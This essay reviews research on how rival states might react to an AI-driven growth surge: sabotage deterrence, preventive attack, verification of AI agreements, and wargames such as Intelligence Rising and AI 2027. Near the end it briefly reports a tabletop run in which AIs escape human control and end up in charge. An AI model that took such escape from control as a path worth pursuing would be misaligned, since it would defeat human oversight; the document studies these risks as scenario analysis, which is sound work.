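Hendrycks and Khoja think vague thresholds can deter as well. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds MAIM to a stricter standard, in which the deterring state must communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to punishing whoever crosses it. The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice a national blackout, even if nobody had defined the limit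 beforehand, while many of a laboratory's own staff might not notice the automation of its last few research tasks.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a better point when they say that their critics are describing the dangers of the race rather than of MAIM. A government that feared domination and couldn't see what its rival was doing might attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. But the policy could add to the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage as officials grasp the stakes, which would also make it easier to order an attack on a false alarm.

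### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is an easy target. Data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be built underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could delay supplies of the best chips for months or years. The RAND critics reply that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough.

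The difficulty of sabotage depends on its aim. To interrupt one large training run, a saboteur might need to disable only a few sites. To end a country's AI development, a saboteur would have to find nearly all of that country's computing, and the 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database hold less than half of the world's total. After an attack, the developer could also move chips from paying customers to its researchers. Sabotage therefore seems better able to delay a developer by months than to stop it for good.

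A threat of sabotage may also fail to deter. The RAND critics observed that a state loses its program if it gives in to the threat and loses the same program if the saboteur succeeds, so it may as well carry on. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops the project, G the gain from finishing it, and C whatever the state loses in an attack beyond the project itself, such as other damaged infrastructure. Carrying on is then worth:

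(1 − s)G − sC

Suppose a state gains G if it completes its AI project, loses C if a rival's sabotage succeeds, and gets zero if it gives up. If C is zero, the state should carry on unless sabotage is certain to succeed. With invented values of 100 for G and 20 for C, the threat of sabotage deters the state only if sabotage would succeed more than 83 percent of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat need not cover all AI development. They would tie it to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and leave slower progress alone. If slower progress were worth 60 to the state in the example, the state would choose that path whenever sabotage of the faster one had more than a one-in-three chance of success. This version of MAIM is much stronger than the one the RAND critics attacked. But it requires the saboteur to tell the two kinds of research apart from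 outside, and the state that slows down has to trust the saboteur to do so correctly.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even if it failed to stop the project. A state that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow the research and reveal the state's intentions.

### Whether the threat of war would hold

Fear of war might instead deter a rival from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as a warning that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and a missile strike on a data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders could reasonably prefer some risk of American domination to a high risk of nuclear war. American leaders might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

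Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. The other three are doubtful. Some of these objections don't apply, because nuclear deterrence depends on retaliating after a strike, whereas a saboteur acts before the superintelligence exists. As Hendrycks and Khoja say, the saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the threat of sabotage can work even if nobody can prove who carried it out. The objections about red lines and visibility still apply, because a state that plans to act before a rival builds superintelligence has to know when to do so.

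Delaney tries to put odds on the whole argument. If China did expect disempowerment, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did that, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The argument then goes through with probability:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

By the same figures, there is about a 17 percent chance that China sabotages the American project and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). This outcome is the most likely to lead to a larger war, and it is two-thirds as likely as the one in which MAIM succeeds. The inputs are Delaney's own judgments, and he notes that they depend on each other, since China would be less willing to sabotage the project if it expected the United States to fight.

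### Why the leader might be the one to attack

Most of this literature considers sabotage by a frightened follower. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, uses this case to argue against a government-run American race to superintelligence. They write that nuclear weapons deter all-out war, but an adversary might judge that it could keep a limited attack from escalating. The attack would only have to destroy enough data centers and chip factories to remove the American lead. The adversary might well prefer that gamble to permanent insecurity.

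If this is right, an adversary holds back only if it doesn't know about the project, has been fooled into thinking it harmless, or still hopes to win. A rival would know about a visible AI growth surge. It might still be fooled about the purpose, because robot factories have a true, innocent explanation, but the main remaining reason to hold back is hope, so a rival's belief that it can still catch up may be what prevents an attack. Russia has less hope of catching up than China. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

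Burdette and Demelash, both writing for RAND, reach a different conclusion about who would attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- the kind of shift in power that a state expects
- how well the various forms of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, either as war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

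The risk of sabotage or attack is greatest when national leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever builds it first will stay ahead. Slow diffusion into the economy and the armed forces makes an attack less likely, because countries that are behind expect to have time to respond.

Burdette and Demelash apply this framework to three scenarios. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of their study, they find that war is unlikely in absolute terms. But a state appears more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one.

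Several factors might explain this. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while one that fears a rival's AGI has to act on a forecast. The leader may also have better weapons and defenses, and its pursuer's program is likely to be smaller. Nuclear history fits this pattern. The United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese programs while it was ahead of both, and the countries that bombed reactors and enrichment plants in Iraq, Syria and Iran were all stronger than their targets. The United States did not attack the Soviet or Chinese program, which also supports the finding that war is unlikely.

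The possibility of attack complicates the idea that visibility gives rivals time to catch up, because the leader could see a rival's buildout too. It could watch the rival clear land, order machine tools and connect substations, and estimate when the rival would catch up. If both economies doubled every year, a rival that started 18 months late would have only about a third as many plants as the leader, so it would also be the easier target.

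The leader would not always have a motive to attack, however. If growth sped up with size, it would pull further ahead anyway. It would have most to gain from a strike when a rival was copying quickly and closing the gap, which is also when that rival would have least reason for war. A rival that responded to a surge peacefully, by copying, might therefore have to protect that effort from the leader.

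### Denial, punishment and reassurance

A state can try to prevent such attacks by making them unlikely to succeed, making them too damaging to the attacker, or making peace more attractive. Mueller describes these three approaches in a chapter in the same collection as Fearon's, and much of the chapter is about their drawbacks.

Denial covers active defenses, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and spare capacity. Burdette and Demelash favor this approach and recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that no small group of sites is essential. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. The defending state has to pay for most of these measures in advance, and they may slow its progress. An attacker can also look for whatever remains unprotected. A cheap enough attack, as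 some cyberattacks are, may be worth trying even with little chance of success.

Threatening retaliation can look cheaper, particularly for a country that already has large armed forces. A threat to hit the attacker's AI industry might not be enough, since a state that is losing the race would gladly give up its own program to destroy the leader's. Harsher threats are less believable. Mueller is fairly confident that nuclear and conventional forces discourage a large armed attack on American or Chinese infrastructure, but thinks an attacker could stay below some threshold without much fear of nuclear retaliation. Nobody knows in advance where that threshold is. Threats also do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous, although an attack small enough to hide will usually do less damage.

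States might reassure each other by being open about their AI projects, by sharing technology or, as Mazarr proposes, by formally pledging not to attack each other's AI. A state could even deliberately leave its data centers vulnerable to show that it isn't preparing for a fight. Mueller doubts that this would be easy for the United States, because its AI industry is so large, has so much duplicate capacity and belongs to private companies.

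These approaches conflict, because a data center can't be both well protected and exposed enough to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues would build data centers in remote places to keep an attack from escalating, while a government relying on punishment might build near towns, so that an attacker would expect a stronger response. Delaney lists opposite policies for people who want MAIM to work and people who want America to win the race. The first group should avoid the very highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see in and don't need to use missiles. The second should harden data centers and learn to train models across many sites.

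A rival that saw the leader hardening its AI project, for example by burying data centers or duplicating chip plants, would know that sabotage was about to become more difficult and might act before the work was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. Mueller favors measures that help one approach without hurting another, such as better ways of identifying an attacker. He also advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, though he admits that companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

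### From data centers to a whole economy

All of these proposals assume that the target is an AI industry. An industrial explosion would add factories, mines and power plants, and the effect of an attack would depend on how much of the total it destroyed. Suppose the leader's industry doubles every T years and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If growth then continues at the same pace, the attack sets the leader back by:

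delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

| Share destroyed | Doubling every 4 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 months | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| 90% | 13 years | 3 years | 10 months |

A faster surge strengthens the motive for preventive war, but it also shortens the delay that a given amount of destruction would cause. Destroying half of a large country's industry would also require a major war, and if the country had nuclear weapons, the attacker might not survive it. The delays could be shorter than the table shows, because designs, software and skills would outlast the buildings.

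Delays could be longer if the attacker hit something that the rest of the industry depended on. Chip factories are the obvious candidate, since they take years to build, and some of the most important are in Taiwan, outside the country whose surge they would supply. An industry with thousands of plants may therefore depend on a few vulnerable sites, at least until the leader has duplicated them.

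Sabotage that might cripple a surge early on would hardly slow it later, because the number of targets would grow along with output. If a surge began with 20 automated plants of equal size and the number doubled every year, an attacker would have to destroy 10 plants to eliminate half the capacity in the first year and 320 to do so five years later. The number of data centers would grow in a similar way as small sites took on more of the computing.

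A rival inclined to attack would feel the most pressure to do so early, when there were only a handful of data centers and factories to destroy. But it would also know least then about whether they were a threat, because the automated sector would still be small enough to pass for part of an ordinary investment boom. By the time national electricity output had doubled and few people doubted what was happening, there would be far too many plants to destroy. A government in that position might settle for covert sabotage, which is cheaper than war and easier to deny. If the alarm proved false, the saboteur could hope that nobody ever found out.

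## Catching up and negotiating while there is time

A rival that detects an AI growth surge early could build its own data centers and factories, or bargain with the leader while each side still has something to offer. Both take time, though less for a rival that starts close behind.

### How far the followers trail

Followers are close behind in AI models. The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long these models take to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

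Other measures show longer gaps. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap in hacking than in general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the gap.

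Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. Closed models have doubled that length about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

All these figures compare released models. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, including those that found the weaknesses in cryptography, so the true lag is longer by an unknown amount.

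The gap in computing is much wider than the gap in models. Huawei's Horinger campus has about as much computing capacity as the world's largest AI data center had in August 2024, which puts it more than two years behind. This compares only single sites, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. But a rival can close a gap in models by downloading or stealing a file, while it has to build or buy computing. With the leader's best model and a tenth of its chips, a rival could run only a tenth as many copies. In a growth surge, the number of copies would matter as much as their quality, because the copies would be doing the work.

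In heavy industry, though, China is ahead of the United States. It generates more than twice as much electricity and installs about half of the world's new industrial robots. The United States could therefore lead an intelligence explosion but trail China in an industrial explosion.

### What a leader can withhold

The United States has mainly tried to slow China by restricting chips. Since October 2022 it has controlled exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and has changed the details several times. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. China is months behind in models but years behind in computing, which suggests that the controls have held back its computing far more than its best models.

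China is preparing its own controls. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers companies that install restricted models overseas, but not those that sell access through websites and apps. It exempts anything already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defense. Another twelve entries in the draft concern solar power, which an all-electric surge would need in enormous quantities.

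Beijing could go further, as AsiaOne reports that officials have discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If China stopped its companies from publishing model weights, Amazon's Ergo would become the best current model other countries could download, and their lag would grow from about three months to about six. According to Mozilla, Washington also debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

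The table gives a rough judgment of what would keep spreading if a leader seriously tried to stop it.

| What spreads | What the leader could do | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Published models and research | Stop publishing more | Everything already out, though it would age quickly |
| Knowledge that something is possible | Keep results secret | Most of it, once anyone sees the results in use |
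| Unreleased models | Tighten security | Whatever spies can steal |
| Access to AI over the internet | Cut off foreign customers | Some use through front companies |
| Robots and machine tools | Stop selling them abroad | Designs that buyers can copy from machines they already own |
| Advanced chips | Control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment | Smuggling, and slower chips made at home |

If a country relied entirely on downloaded models and nobody published new ones, those models would lose value fast. By Mozilla's figures, closed models would go from handling tasks 1.74 times as long as the downloaded models can to nearly eight times as long within a year. Ideas and designs are therefore the hardest things to contain, but they would help only a rival that had the chips, power and factories to use them.

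### When both sides would slow down

A rival that could not catch up might still negotiate. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports. But a deal that removed the motive for war would have to limit what each side builds, share the gains, let each side check on the other, and still bind the stronger side after it had pulled ahead.

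Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when two countries would accept limits at all. Their model assumes the following:

- Two identical countries each choose between normal and accelerated development, without knowing the other's choice.
- Exactly one of them reaches AGI first. It gains A and the other gains B.
- If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than one half.
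- If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons in the wrong hands, or conflict between great powers.
- Both countries know all of these values and agree on them.

Each country will accelerate, whatever the other does, if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off slowing down but each has an incentive to race whatever the other does. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 16, so the countries race if the shared cost is 10. If the cost is 20, mutual slowing becomes stable, but mutual racing is still stable too, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate. Each therefore needs some way to check that the other has slowed.

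The winner could also agree in advance to share the gains. If it promised the loser 20, A would fall to 80 and B would rise to 40. The left side of the formula would then be 8, low enough for mutual slowing even at a shared cost of 10. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that such rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behavior. A yearly share of output would meet those conditions better than a single payment.

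A longer version of the game lets the countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and each country sticks to one strategy throughout, mutual slowing is stable when:

((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

C is a country's payoff per round when both go slowly, and F is its payoff if it accelerates alone. With the original numbers and a shared cost of 10, the term in square brackets is 6. C then has to exceed F by only about 0.7 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, but by 6 if the chance is 50 percent. Limits are therefore much easier to agree on while AGI still seems distant. Abraham and colleagues also find that countries can sustain slow development by threatening to race if the other side cheats, provided AGI remains unlikely enough in each round.

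*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. When its game is played once, two rival countries that would grow fastest by cooperating sabotage each other instead. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as does adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible only when dangers that threaten both countries build up over time.

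In both studies, restraint depends on a shared danger, which applies less well to an industrial explosion. A government might slow its AI research because it feared losing control of the result. It would have much less reason to fear its own factories, so the shared danger from faster growth might be small even if the rival intensely feared falling behind. A deal on factories would have to rely more on sharing the gains.

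### A bargain over battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that great powers can stop an expensive race when they can count what each side is building. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The powers scrapped many of these ships, including some still under construction, and mostly stopped building new ones for a decade.

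The United States could probably have outbuilt everyone, but Congress was reluctant to pay for it. Japan wanted a ratio of 70 percent rather than 60, but American codebreakers had read its diplomats' instructions and knew it would settle for less. Japan accepted 60 percent in return for an American promise not to add fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, which made the larger American fleet less threatening in Japan's own waters.

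The treaty provided for no inspectors, but a battleship took about three years to build in a well-known shipyard, so a rival could notice a violation long before the ship sailed. Battleships also had no civilian use, and foreigners could estimate their size without going aboard. But the treaty did not limit the number of smaller cruisers, and the navies began competing in those instead. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

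The closest modern counterpart to a battleship is a very large data center. A limit on the size of each site would be fairly easy to check, but developers could respond with smaller sites and better algorithms, much as the navies turned to cruisers. This kind of treaty would work less well for robot factories, since each side would need them for ordinary production and could build one in far less than three years.

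### Inspections that reveal too much

Outsiders could check some limits without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden data centers and training runs. Five need no access to the other country: satellite and thermal images, informants, energy use, customs records, and financial records. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two would rely on chips that could report their location or any unauthorized use.

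Each method has weaknesses. For example, a government could release a data center's heat into a large body of water or buy equipment through shell companies. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods so that one detects what another misses. But methods that need no access mostly reveal large violations. Inspectors would have to enter a known data center to learn what it is training, and they would probably also need the chips there to record their own computations.

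Going inside creates a different problem, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe in Why Arms Control Is So Rare (2020). A state wants inspections thorough enough to catch a rival's cheating, but the same inspections can show the rival where the state is weak. A deal is possible only if:

access needed to prove compliance < access that would endanger the inspected state

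Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together these rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. American intelligence used weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the forces that protected Saddam Hussein, so access that could show Iraq had disarmed could also help its enemies find him.

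Battleships easily met the condition because proving compliance required almost no access, but AI may not meet it because inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies and military systems.

### Making military AI easier to recognize

If military AI looked different from civilian AI, inspectors would need less access. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe point out that governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart.

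Their proposed cartel of leading states and companies would deliberately create similar differences. Members could put cryptographic marks in military AI, run it on special chips and separate networks, and require reasoning that people can follow. They would audit one another and supply military AI only to allies that accepted the same rules. Companies might join to keep their customers. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

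The cartel depends on conditions that a surge might remove. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the great powers reach each stage of AI at nearly the same time, that no member can keep a lead secret for long, and that cheating brings only a limited advantage. If AGI gave the first state to build it a chance to eliminate its rivals, no great power could safely join. Marks on military systems would also do little about a factory full of civilian robots, because a government planning to break the rules would leave the marks off. The cartel is more promising as a way to limit suspicion before a surge than as a way to control one.

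### Whether knowing a rival's position calms a race

The case for verification depends on rivals being safer when they know more about each other. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman challenged this in Racing to the Precipice (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a precaution level from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill level minus its precaution level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's precaution level is also the probability that its AI is safe.

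Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If two teams know each other's skill, the stronger team's precautions are:

precautions = lead in skill ÷ e

They cannot exceed 1. If the leader took more precautions than this, the follower would cut its own and overtake. Two teams that know they are equally skilled therefore take no precautions at all.

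If enmity is total and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager revised this result in Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races (2024). Their model keeps the trade-off between safety and speed, but better performance makes victory more likely rather than certain, and the loser's carelessness can also contribute to a disaster. Sharing information can then reduce or increase the danger, because rivals may discover that they are far apart and stop cutting corners on safety, or that they are close and cut more. Overall, a race in which everyone's abilities are public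 is less dangerous than one in which each side knows only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

The revised model is more realistic for countries, because chance affects any large project. But it is uncertain how decisive a small lead would be. If growth sped up with size, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming, and publishing each side's position might make both more reckless.

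Both models concern carelessness rather than war, and reducing one danger can increase the other. A follower only three months behind has good reason to hope it can catch up, which weakens its motive to attack. But it also has the most to gain from skipping safety tests.

### Promises from the stronger side

Even a well-monitored deal would face the commitment problem once the leader no longer needed its rivals' consent. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to.

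Most ways of signaling good intentions fail because an aggressive government would copy them. It would gladly spend money to look peaceful, since it has even more to gain than a restrained government from avoiding an early attack. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but only if:

penalty ≥ what an aggressive government would gain from domination

Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough to make a dominant country keep its promises, because it would depend less on what others thought of it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest putting something valuable under others' control. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it didn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A surge would quickly weaken such a guarantee. Assets worth 10 percent of national output would be worth only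 0.3 percent after output had doubled five times, unless the United States kept adding to them.

Some weaker measures could start sooner. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, give Congress more say over a first strike, and stop exempting secret AI weapons programs from full reporting to Congress. More speculative proposals include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to verify that these weapons had this limit and could not be tricked. They would also want to know that the United States had no large arsenal without such limits.

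These measures would probably fail in the hardest case, when rivals are certain that the United States alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage and will want to use it against them. Doubt makes reassurance easier. Suppose a rival puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 80 percent, the chance that America would then get it at 70 percent, and the chance that America would then use it at 50 percent:

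0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

In the earlier example of preventive war, a one-in-six chance of a large adverse shift was enough to cause an attack. If American promises halved the last figure to 25 percent, the total would fall to 14 percent, just below the one-in-six threshold. The figures are invented, but they show how a promise that nobody fully believes could still prevent a war.

However, the proposal leaves out much of what a rival would fear from a growth surge. A country could keep its promise not to threaten anyone's survival and still outgrow everyone, then use its wealth to get its way in every dispute. Stronger promises about trade, territory or shares of output might be necessary, but Patell and Guest worry that rivals could use the process to make unreasonable demands.

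### Security without a deal

Two strategies from RAND require less trust from a rival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes combining pledges of restraint with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience throughout society. He wants each side to remain able to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect an AI-aided strike to go unpunished.

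Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would offer complete dominance. This assumption fits industrial growth better than software progress, since even fast industrial growth takes years to transform an economy. It looks less secure for an intelligence explosion now that AI progress has sped up. But even if no single step was dramatic, a country whose neighbor doubled its output every year would face a decisive change within a few years.

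The AGI Rideout strategy relies less on agreement. Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, could survive a surprise attack, so neither superpower had to fire first in a crisis. A state can build Rideout's equivalents, a resilient AI industry and counters to AI-enabled weapons, without knowing exactly how far its rival has progressed.

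A lagging rival would find this approach harder to sustain as the leader grew. If the leader's arms production doubled every year and the rival's stayed the same, each dollar of the rival's defenses would have to counter twice as many weapons as the year before. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because a few surviving warheads could deter an invasion however large the leader's economy became. Rideout would therefore work best for a nuclear-armed rival that was confident that AI could not find or disable its weapons.

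## Wargames and scenarios of rivals facing an AI buildup

No government has yet seen a rival's economy double in a year, so researchers have used wargames and written scenarios to explore how a government might react. In a wargame, players choose their actions, but the designers decide what players can see and what those actions achieve. In a written scenario, the writers also choose the actions.

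### When the runner-up attacks

One such game is Intelligence Rising, which academics at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere began developing in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and a game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

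Each turn covers two years. Every team picks two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others are choosing, and a facilitator then works out the results. A team can keep its research or actions secret, so that rivals have to spy to learn about them. Dice rolls partly determine whether spying and attacks succeed, and whether the most advanced AI turns out to be safe.

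In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing that AI. The attackers had learned of the leader's project from its published research or by hacking. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a runner-up would feel justified in attacking because no treaty guaranteed its independence once the leader had won. This is the same commitment problem that appears in mathematical models. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to seize its chip factories, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons.

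Players tried to negotiate, but usually late. Talks held under time pressure seldom satisfied both states, and hurried agreements often collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting in the last minutes. Only a few games produced a deal to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. When the facilitator then privately asked each party whether it would comply, at least one usually cheated. Agreements also tended to break down after a Republican won the White House from a Democrat, though players differed widely in how they portrayed the new president. The best outcomes followed years of trust-building and strict verification.

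Theft was more common than war. Teams stole AI models or research secrets in many games, often without the victim noticing until near the end. Partly because of these thefts, several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn.

The facilitators noticed that a buildup of armed force could be less destabilizing than a buildup of hacking ability. They suggested that this might be because teams built up their armed forces in public but could build up hacking ability in secret. This is only weak evidence that visibility is a safeguard, because it rests on the impression of three facilitators rather than a count. Players also seemed to think that hacking broke fewer norms, so they may have been more willing to use it for that reason instead.

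The rules account for some of the other results. Teams could win by accumulating power, which encouraged rivalry. The facilitator also made cheating harder when teams had put more effort into verification, so the finding that verification helps partly reflects what the designers already believed. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team chose to block all chip exports to China, the moderator, not the players, decided that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan.

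### Deciding what a foreign program means

RAND's Day After AGI exercises begin with a crisis, and players advise the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

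These sessions last two hours. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

Players in Two Moonshots learned about the Chinese program from reports at the start, so they didn't have to detect it. They still disagreed about what it meant. They had to judge whether China could keep to its timetable, whether the American company's claim was true, and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who worried most about falling behind recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who worried more about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

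The same warning therefore led some players to advise racing and others to advise talking, depending on what they already believed about AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage also wanted to act faster, even if this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They would have shortened the decision stage of the response lag but checked the evidence less carefully.

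Nobody played China, so the exercise can't show whether Beijing would have accepted an understanding or how it would have answered a hostile move. It also doesn't establish how the United States would have learned of the program. Predd and colleagues say American intelligence reports a decision by the party, while Girven says China announces the program. A real government would interpret these differently, since an announcement might be propaganda and a secret decision might never be discovered.

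The sum that alarmed the players also looks smaller now. American businesses spend roughly $200 billion on computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells every three months. A Chinese program of that size would still be a large change for China, but its cost alone would no longer show that China was about to overtake the United States.

### Who wants the deal

Kokotajlo and four colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They have their own tabletop game, which can last six hours or more. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in this game. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable.

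Two runs of this game reversed which side, the leader or the follower, asked for a pause. In the first, the American government took the dangers of AI seriously and led an international agreement to stop development for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States and wouldn't support it. China accepted the American deal because it would probably have lost the race otherwise, and people stayed in control.

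In the second game, China's leaders feared both American dominance and AI that escaped human control, while the United States and its leading company behaved as the organizers expected they would in reality. China had much less to bargain with because the United States had far more computing power. The two sides reached no agreement, and the AIs ended up in charge. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal, though the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

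China could see that it was behind in both runs, so knowing its position did not decide whether talks succeeded. The outcome depended much more on whether the leader wanted a deal. Two runs are very weak evidence, especially because the organizers assigned each government's attitude in advance, but they suggest that early warning helps a follower negotiate only if it still has something the leader needs.

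In the second run, conventional missiles destroyed data centers and with them much of the world's computing power. Taiwan immediately became more important, because each month's output of new chips from its factories was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. A strike intended to end a race could therefore start a fight over the chip factories needed to rebuild.

### What China learns, and from whom

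*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. The table traces what China knows and how it responds.

| Date in the scenario | What China knows | What it does or considers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Its companies are about six months behind and short of chips | Begins merging their research, sends most new chips to one giant site, and considers blockading or invading Taiwan |
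| Early 2027 | OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-2, that greatly speeds up AI research | Steals the model |
| August 2027 | An intelligence explosion is under way, and America has far more computing | Orders more spying and thinks more seriously about Taiwan |
| 2028 onward | Both countries have robot factories and AI far beyond human ability | Builds up its arms, then accepts a treaty |

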